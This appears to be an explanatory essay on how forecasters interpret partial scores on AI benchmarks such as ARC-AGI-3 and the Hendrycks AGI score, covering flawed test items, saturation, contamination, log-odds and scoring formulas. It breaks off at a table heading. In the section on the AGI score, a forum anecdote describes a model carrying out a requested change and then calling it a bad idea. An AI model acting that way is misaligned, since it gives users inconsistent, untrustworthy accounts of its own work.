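# What partial success on AI benchmark suites reveals about progress toward general intelligence

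## What a partial score is and how forecasters read it

A benchmark suite is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and often with people. For much of a suite's useful life, the best systems get a partial score, well above the minimum and well below the maximum. Forecasters use these scores as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth and level of human mental ability. They disagree about how strong this evidence is.

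A result from September 2026 shows the disagreement. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, tried OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. François Chollet, who created the tests, said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew much less from the same score. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on launch day, he called the result impressive but said it was not proof of AGI, and predicted "loads of problems with open-ended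 real world tasks".

### What goes into the number

In the simplest case, the score is the fraction of tasks that a system solves. It describes the model only in one particular test set-up, and the Astra result shows how much the set-up can matter.

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The "Provider Adapter" harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra's best score was 99.9%. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software. That seems too strong, since the adapter preserves reasoning that the model produced. But whether Astra's score is partial at all depends on which harness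 is meant.

The score also depends on the computing budget. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Oddly, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, twice the low-effort figure. Higher spending didn't mean a higher score either, since the low-effort run cost $38,166 and the maximum-effort run cost $26,098.

Test makers also change their tests. Constantin reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the Astra launch. A revision can change how models rank. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. When reviewers removed its faulty questions, DeepSeek-R1 went from third-lowest to second place. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites that case and adds examples of bad grading. On one GSM8K question, the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although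 the question wrote prices with two decimals.

### Faulty questions, saturation and contamination

If some questions have wrong answer keys, even a perfect system cannot score 100%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on a set of maths questions to 42% on GSM8K, citing Truong and colleagues.

The 42% appears to be a count misread as a percentage. Truong and colleagues used a statistical method to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine tests, and experts then checked them. In the worst test, 42 of the 50 had real flaws, which is 84%. The AI Index chart shows 42%. It also shows 9%, 23% and 31%, which cannot be shares of 50 questions, so all nine numbers are probably counts. Even the correct 84% covers only the most suspicious questions, so it is a poor guide to the share of flawed questions in the whole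 test.

Truong and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of all GSM8K questions are invalid. The annotations they use mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or about 9%, and their own expert found another 16. They also reviewed the first 100 questions as one popular leaderboard grades them and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grader. The fault rate therefore depends on whether one counts grading errors. Faults of this size matter a great deal when several systems score between 90% and 95%, though they hardly matter when the best system scores 20%.

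A suite is saturated when the best systems all score so near the top, say 96% to 97%, that it can no longer rank them. According to Stanford HAI, suites that their makers expected to last for years now saturate within months. The best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions built to be hard for AI. On OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance.

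The report puts SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, at "close to 100%" in 2025, but the accompanying chart expresses scores as a percentage of a human baseline. The raw scores the report lists for leading models that autumn are about 76% to 77%, so the result looks complete only when measured against that baseline.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) tries to measure saturation across 60 suites of text tasks by comparing the five best systems on each. A suite is saturated if the gap between first and fifth place is within measurement noise and the scores are near the apparent ceiling. If the systems bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Its index puts 29 of the 60 suites at high or very high saturation.

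The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large suites from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a suite of n questions as if it had only √n, which inflates the estimated noise. If the best system scores 90% on a suite of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, their index, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.96 ("very high"). Counting all 400 questions lowers it to 0.44 ("moderate"). The ranking of suites stays similar under such changes, but fewer than a quarter of the suites keep their category. The finding that older and smaller suites saturate more is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

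Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, have got into a model's training data. A model that has seen a maths problem with its solution may reproduce the answer without working it out. Keeping the questions secret can stop a model from memorising answers, but developers can still train it on similar questions. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private suites, though only four of their 60 suites were private, too few to be conclusive.

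### Three readings of a partial score

On the progress reading, a rising partial score shows how far AI has come toward general intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, holds a strong version of this view. Before the Astra launch, he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he also admitted that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI executives suggested Astra could mark the moment when AI equals human capabilities.

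The best argument for this reading is breadth. Any single test may have flaws, but in 2025 scores rose together in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, and on suites built from tasks that earlier systems had failed. Unrelated tricks are unlikely to explain that. Still, the rises are not independent, because the same few companies work on all these tests at once. A rise also shows that systems are improving without showing how far they still have to go. Forecasters often treat it as evidence of both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets tend to move toward earlier AGI dates after major model releases.

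Chollet's work provides the main argument for the missing-ability reading, which holds that unsolved tasks mark an ability current methods lack. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, summarise his objection to ordinary benchmarks: developers can raise scores with large amounts of data or narrow optimisation, so a system's success reveals little about how well it generalises. If he is right, the informative tasks are those that ordinary people find easy and machines still fail. ARC Prize describes its tests as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. The AI Index gives another example of such a task, reading analog clocks. The best model on one test was correct 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people, although a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

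On this reading, a score of 60% does not mean that AI is 60% of the way to general intelligence, since all the real difficulty may lie in the remaining 40%. When a system does solve the marked tasks, people who hold this view should conclude that the gap has shrunk, as Chollet did when he brought his forecast forward. The weakness of this view is that someone can always design another test that machines fail; ARC-AGI is in its third generation. ARC Prize did say before Astra, at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, that full marks would not prove AGI. But a claim about a missing ability is useful only if its author says beforehand what the ability is and which result would show that a machine has it.

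Marcus takes the narrow-skill reading, that a score shows skill at tasks like those in the test and little beyond them. He granted that Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he has urged on AI researchers for nearly a decade, but called the robustness of that capability "THE key question". He expects AI to perform best in "verifiable" domains, where a computer can check the answer. Any automatically scored benchmark is such a domain, and developers can use the same kind of checking to train their models. Benchmarks may therefore test AI on just the kinds of tasks it does best. ARC Prize partly concedes this, acknowledging that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and not claiming that they represent the complexity of the real world.

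Fletcher and Khan point out that search engines have outdone every human at recalling facts for at least a decade, yet nobody calls them AGI. They would treat matching people on one kind of task as evidence of specialised competence. They also admit that a single system now performs plausibly in a wide range of contexts, which anyone defending the narrow-skill reading has to explain. Marcus names results that would count against his view. In 2024 he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks, and as far as Marcus knew when Astra came out, no AI had done any of them.

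### Partial relative to which AGI

A partial score can't be read as a fraction of the way to general intelligence, because there is no agreed definition of general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, a score on unfamiliar games is directly relevant. OpenAI's charter refers to autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", in which case the same score matters only if skill at the games carries over to jobs. Google DeepMind uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan point out that such definitions don't specify whether the standard is the best human at each task, a randomly chosen person, or some average.

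The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Validity and latent ability

The dispute between the readings is largely about validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes construct validity as how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Truong and colleagues found a failure of construct validity in a safety benchmark that used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that wrote about an actual bird scored better than models that understood the slang. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. For example, a coding score has criterion validity if higher-scoring systems also produce more code that working programmers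 accept.

Mathematical reasoning is an example of a latent ability, one that testers can't observe directly but infer from many scores, as a teacher infers skill from exam answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions for this inference. Scores on different maths tests should rise and fall together, and the pattern should distinguish mathematics from other abilities. If maths scores track translation scores as closely as they track each other, the tests may be measuring something more general, or the scores may simply reflect that newer models are better at most things.

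### Percentage points and log-odds

Testers often link latent ability to success with an S-shaped logistic curve. In its plainest form, the Rasch model, a system with ability θ solves a task of difficulty z with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Far below that point the curve is nearly flat, so a real gain in ability moves the score very little. It steepens in the middle and flattens again near the top. To turn the curve into a straight line, one takes the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

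log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − z.

Equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability, if the model holds. Equal steps in percentage points are not:

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as a rise from 10% to 12%. At low scores, each doubling adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. A forecaster who dismisses a rise from 2% to 4% because it is only two percentage points may be missing a large change.

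The scale has its own trap, which is that small differences near either end become enormous. On a suite of 100 questions, the rise from 2% to 4% consists of two more correct answers, which could be luck. Astra's scores with the adapter ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% depending on reasoning effort. The difference between the 98.6% it got at maximum effort and its best score of 99.9% is 2.65 in log-odds. The entire rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is 2.99. (ARC-AGI-3 also takes into account how many moves a system needs, so the formula fits it only loosely.)

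Anyone who reports only a total score is in effect assuming that it contains everything a system's answers reveal about its ability. Truong and colleagues prove that this is true only if there is a single ability and every question follows the Rasch curve. They add that real benchmarks are at best nearly one-dimensional. Two systems can each score 50% by solving opposite halves of a suite, and someone who holds the missing-ability reading will want to know which half each one solved.

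The last tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under another. Suppose a forecaster thinks a certain score has a 30% chance of occurring if current methods will lead to AGI and a 10% chance if they won't. Seeing that score triples the odds that they will. Much of the disagreement over Astra is about the second probability. Someone who thinks narrow skill would produce a high score anyway has little reason to change their forecast after seeing one.

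## The 57% AGI score: averaging ten human abilities

A forecaster can read a partial score as a distance from general intelligence only if a full score means general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to provide such a scale. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and gives such an AI an "AGI score" of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%.

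### From intelligence tests to an AGI score

The list of abilities behind the score comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. For over a century, researchers have given many mental tests to large numbers of people and looked for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. Each group points to a latent ability. CHC theory arranges these abilities in layers, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, broad ones such as reasoning above them, and a general factor called *g* at the top. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory to some degree.

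Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%, leaving out physical abilities such as motor skill and touch. They divided each ability into parts worth a few points and set a standard for each part. Some standards are school exams. For example, an AI earns both science points if it gets the top mark on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, in two of physics, chemistry and biology. Other standards come from psychologists' tests, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles in which one has to find the rule behind a pattern. An AI earns no points on these puzzles if it does worse than the median person, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 points from the 90th. Graders run the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, so it is worth 4 points in total.

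The tests of memory storage changed the most when adapted for machines. In one, the AI reads a 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then answers questions about the plot. The questions come in a new session, with internet search and other external tools switched off, so the AI can't look back at the text.

Graders may use the best tests available at the time, along with their own judgement, instead of the fixed set of questions in an ordinary benchmark suite. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different totals. This flexibility makes it harder for developers to raise a model's score by training on the test, but it also makes the score harder to reproduce.

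### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | School science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Proofreading a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Recalling a short list of words, images or sounds | 2 | 4 |
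| Long-term memory storage | Retelling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so its overall score would be at least as high under any set of weights. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because part of it came from giving the model new kinds of input and output. GPT-4 could not process images or sound in these tests, and 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 added are for vision, hearing, and holding images in working memory.

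Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. Their knowledge came from training, and they kept nothing from one session to the next. This score stayed at zero while the total doubled in two and a half years, which is a very clear example in favor of the missing-ability reading.

### Whether 57% means 57% of the way

The score counts missing points without regard to how hard each one is to gain, so it is an unreliable measure of the distance left to AGI. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, also co-wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which puts GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI". Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. By their account, 33 of GPT-5's 43 missing points require only routine work, while the other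 10 require a breakthrough.

Weak perception also probably explains missing points in several abilities. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on the Raven's puzzles when given a description instead of a picture. GPT-5 therefore probably lost its two points for finding rules more because it misread the pictures than because it reasoned badly. All six points it lost on working memory involve images or sounds, and it lost ten more on vision and hearing. Better perception could raise four of the ten scores at once and look like broad progress.

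The score also uses thresholds, so a system can improve without gaining points. A system gets 2 points for visual perception if it masters one of five tasks and 4 if it masters all five, so going from one task to four adds nothing. Visual reasoning requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of one of them, a spatial test called SPACE, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o, but still got zero for visual reasoning. Another 4 points require a model to make up answers to factual questions (hallucinate) less than 5% of the time. GPT-5's rate was over 30%. A successor at 6% would gain nothing, but a further small improvement to below 5% would add all 4 points.

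No ability can contribute more than 10 points, however far a system surpasses people. This cap prevents a system that excels at mathematics but has no memory from scoring as an all-rounder. But GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so later AI advances in the subject can't raise the total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this limit and define AI that can carry out all AI research independently as a separate category, which may arrive before or after AGI. Anyone mainly concerned about that kind of AI could therefore see it arrive while the AGI score is still below 100%.

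Equal weights are a convention too. GPT-5 would score 66% if the three abilities closest to schoolwork (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) counted double, and 50% if the three kinds of memory did. The weights within an ability matter even more. Adaptation is worth one point out of a hundred, and the framework tests it with a card-sorting game whose hidden rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this skill is related to the set of games called ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's result on those games led Chollet to bring his AGI forecast forward, but the same advance might add only one point to the AGI score.

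It is unclear how people would score on this scale. A total of 100% requires mastering everything tested, including competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus, so many university graduates would score lower. Hendrycks and colleagues based some thresholds on human results but report totals only for the two models. If a typical graduate would score 80%, for example, then 57% is closer to human level than it looks.

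Even so, Khoja based a forecast on the score, and it is better designed than "halfway" suggests. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Because each ability is worth 10 points, a system with no memory storage can't score above 90%, so reaching his threshold requires solving the hardest problem on his list. His median is close to what a straight line would give. The score rose 30 points in about 29 months to reach GPT-5's 57%, and another 38 points at that pace would take until autumn 2028. But extending that line assumes that memory storage will start to improve, and its score was zero at both the start and the end of that period. When Khoja and Hiscott's essay was later republished on Substack, Khoja added that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast.

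### Human abilities in a machine

CHC theory describes how test scores vary from person to person. People who reason well also tend to have good working memories, and correlations like this justify treating a short test as a sign of a broad ability. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but cannot remember anything from the day before, a combination that is very unusual in a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that people's scores on reasoning tests predict their scores on other mental tests, and that this need not be true of AI, so they give every ability the same weight instead of favouring reasoning. This is reasonable, but it gives up much of what the theory was supposed to provide. CHC theory is the best-supported account of human intelligence, but if the correlations don't hold for AI, that support doesn't show that these ten abilities are the right way to divide a machine's intelligence.

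A more modest defence is available. One can treat the ten abilities as a checklist of what human minds do, and a checklist doesn't need correlations. If people can remember a story for two days and an AI can't, that is a real difference, however the scores of other AIs are distributed. The score then loses its claim to measure general intelligence in the psychologists' sense. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, psychometrics already has a definition of general intelligence, and the AGI score leaves *g* out altogether. (Whether a single factor explains scores across AI models is a separate question, which the Epoch Capabilities Index takes up.)

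One advantage of an independent theory is that AI companies can't rewrite it when a model fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, gives the framework partial credit for this. The audit also lists the choices graders still have to make, including how to adapt the human tests, weight the abilities, set the conditions for testing memory, and combine the results.

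Because of contamination, passing a human test may also show less about a machine than about a person. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore accept most exam results only if the system also passes checks for memorisation, such as answering reworded questions. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the week after the paper came out, raises a different worry. Its author had asked a language model to make a change, then asked whether it had been a good idea, and the model replied, in effect, "absolutely not". The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. It's hard to say which of the ten abilities this failure belongs to, and a system with full marks on all of them might still behave that way.

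Gary Marcus, who took the narrow-skill reading of Astra's result, also co-authored the definition. He evidently does not think benchmark scores settle the matter. He introduced Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by complaining that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores with "real world flexibility".

### Penalising an uneven profile

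A system that scores 60% on all ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100% on five and 20% on the other five. If most real work draws on several abilities at once, the first system will do a fair amount of each task, while the second will keep failing at any step that needs one of its weak abilities.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that tells them apart. It uses the generalised mean. For ability scores s₁ to s₁₀ and a chosen exponent p, this is

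Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

At p = 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average, in which a strong ability fully makes up for a weak one. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. As p approaches 0, Mₚ approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. For B this is √(100 × 20), or about 45%. At p = −1, Mₚ is the harmonic mean, which for B is 2 / (1/100 + 1/20), or 33%. Since no value of p is obviously right, Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get his coherence score.

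| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% on all ten | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: five at 100%, five at 20% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 45% |
| GPT-4, from Fourati | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5, from Fourati | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, a point above the total in the published tables. With the published ability scores, his method gives 23%.

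The lower score is no easier to interpret as a distance, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is a quarter of the way to AGI. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny floor value, and the result depends heavily on which value he picks. His figures fit a floor of one millionth of full marks. If the floor were 1% of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its coherence score 36%. The tests can't show which floor is right, because the smallest step they record is a tenth of an ability.

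The choice also makes the measure very sensitive to a change in a single ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that gets 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, to 60%, while its coherence score would rise from 23% to about 54%. A large jump is appropriate if memory really is the bottleneck. But the formula would produce the same jump if the zero had been in speed instead, because it takes no account of which ability is weak.

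Dividing abilities more finely also lowers the result. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score there falls from 70% to 19%, entirely because of the one-point adaptation test and the half marks for finding rules. He takes this as evidence that even 24% is too generous, but it seems better evidence that the method gives lower scores when more sub-skills are listed.

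Fourati's other argument is that 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle set in the ARC-AGI series. But percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit, and almost any number will match a score on some test. His appendix lists GPT-5.1 at 88% on a set of hard science questions and 1% on a set of contest mathematics problems. It also reports a coherence score of 67% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 17 ordinary benchmarks, none of which tests long-term memory storage as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Fourati himself warns that no such percentage can measure progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

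Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have replied to him, but they had already conceded his main point in their paper. They call the total potentially misleading and give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Both kinds of average give 100% only to a system with full marks on everything, but they differ on partial scores, which are the only scores any system has so far.

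How much an uneven profile matters depends on whether one ability can stand in for another. Developers already compensate for missing memory by giving models very long inputs, and for unreliable recall by letting them search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Month-long projects could test this claim. If agents that rely on notes and long inputs do such projects as well as people do, the zero for memory storage matters much less than Fourati's formula implies. If their performance drops sharply as projects get longer, the ordinary average overstates their ability.

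### Google DeepMind's list

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues published a rival design from Google DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They say existing efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They too list ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

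DeepMind's list of ten abilities includes attention, metacognition and social cognition, but has no separate entries for mathematics or reading. The model that made a change and then called it a bad idea would arguably lose marks for metacognition. The list leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues would still measure it. GPT-5's 3 out of 10 for speed would therefore not count against its generality on this list.

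The larger difference is in the scoring. Burnell and colleagues want a broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education to take the same tests as the AI, under the same conditions and with the same tools. This would give a profile showing the percentage of those people the AI outperforms on each ability, with no total score. In their view, scoring below the median on any ability suggests a significant weakness, while scoring above the median on all ten suggests that the system will probably do well in many real-world settings.

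Few people would score above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Even if scores were normally distributed and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, only one in eleven would. A system as capable as most people can therefore fail criteria that, like these and the Metaculus questions discussed later, require a pass on every part.

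The design is still a plan, and the paper's three profiles are hypothetical. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how each ability relates to performance on real tasks (criterion validity). Many of the abilities on the list also lack good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

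### No scores since GPT-5

There appears to be no published AGI score for any model released in 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official website for the definition still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 paper's figures for a frontier model. The 57% score describes a model that is more than a year old and does not measure the current state of AI.

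Before testing anything, a new grader would have to decide whether to allow tools in the memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for these tests. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use, though they admit this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. An agent that writes notes to itself and reads them back two days later might get zero for memory storage under the first rule and most of the 10 points under the second.

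## ARC-AGI: from under 1% to near full marks in six months

A rule about memory can change an AGI score by up to 10 points. A similar rule raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%. On each of the three versions of ARC-AGI, the best AI systems started near zero and ended near the top, and each climb was faster than the one before.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

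In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Under this definition, if two systems reach the same level at a task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

A test of this needs tasks that nobody has practised and that don't reward facts learned elsewhere. The ARC-AGI tasks therefore contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and assume only a basic grasp of objects, geometry, simple physics and creatures with goals.

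Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) gives a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for a typical task in the first version and about five minutes in the second, where several rules interact.

ARC-AGI-3 requires test takers to find the evidence themselves by playing games, whereas the first two versions supply it all at the start. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities the games are meant to test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, deciding what to aim for, and planning.

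### One game from the inside

The game tu93 has a code instead of a title, because a title might give away the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. No text explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

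At first, a player can only press something and compare the new picture with the old one. The game tu93 turns out to be a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes how Astra played it in PRO-LONG, an experimental harness that let the model write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added one for the rules of combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

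The first level of each game is a tutorial, easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it (once in 355 tries in one game). Later levels require the player to combine several ideas learned earlier, and they take many more moves. In another game, people finish the first level in fewer than five actions and need about 50 for the sixth.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game without instructions, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) refers to this standard. A typical person would score much less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the testers' logs that they averaged 48% on the public games.

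### Why 4% can mean every game solved

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. For each level, let h be the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and let a be the number the AI took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the game score is

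E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + 3·S₃ + 4·S₄ + 5·S₅) / 15,

and E cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the system finished. The total score is the average of E over all games. Thinking is free: only moves in the game count as actions.

Squaring makes slow play very expensive:

| How the system plays a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes all levels in the human number of actions | 100% |
| Finishes the first four levels in the human number | 67% |
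| Finishes all levels in twice the human number | 25% |
| Finishes all levels in three times the human number | 11% |
| Finishes all levels in five times the human number | 4% |
| Finishes only the first level in the human number | 7% |
| Finishes only the first level in five times the human number | 0.3% |

A system can therefore get a low score even if it solves a large share of the games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would fit a system that finished every level but took about 3.6 times as many actions as people, or one that played as efficiently as people but finished very few levels.

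The scoring formula limits how much the first kind of explanation can account for. ARC Prize stops a run when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any finished level earns at least about 4% credit. At a total score of 0.5%, finished levels can make up at most about an eighth of the total weight, so the models tested at launch did fail most of the test.

### The first two versions

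For years, a simple program beat language models on ARC-AGI-1. The winning program in the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. GPT-4o was far more useful than the winning program for nearly everything else, so a partial score evidently didn't rank systems by general ability.

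Then OpenAI trained models to reason at length before answering. The first, o1-preview, scored 18% in September 2024, according to ARC Prize. Three months later, o3 scored 75.7% within the normal spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The same post notes that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks.

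This episode best supports the missing-ability reading. Chollet had said that language models lacked something, larger models of the same kind kept failing, and a new method then raised the scores. But his diagnosis didn't indicate how long a solution would take. Anyone who extrapolated the trend from 2020 to early 2024 would have expected it to take decades.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% by June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

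Some of that rise probably came from training on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of grid tasks, check its solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, whether on purpose or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's numbering for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the numbering.

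Very small systems also did surprisingly well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports a score of 13.33% on the public tasks for a program with no neural network. Neither system is close to general intelligence, so a partial score on ARC-AGI-2 can come from quite narrow skill, even if the large models got their scores in some other way.

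### From 0.26% to 62.7%

ARC Prize's launch post for ARC-AGI-3 reported a frontier AI score of 0.26%. The technical report lists slightly higher scores, the highest being 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table below tracks the best official scores since then, using standard-harness results for Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

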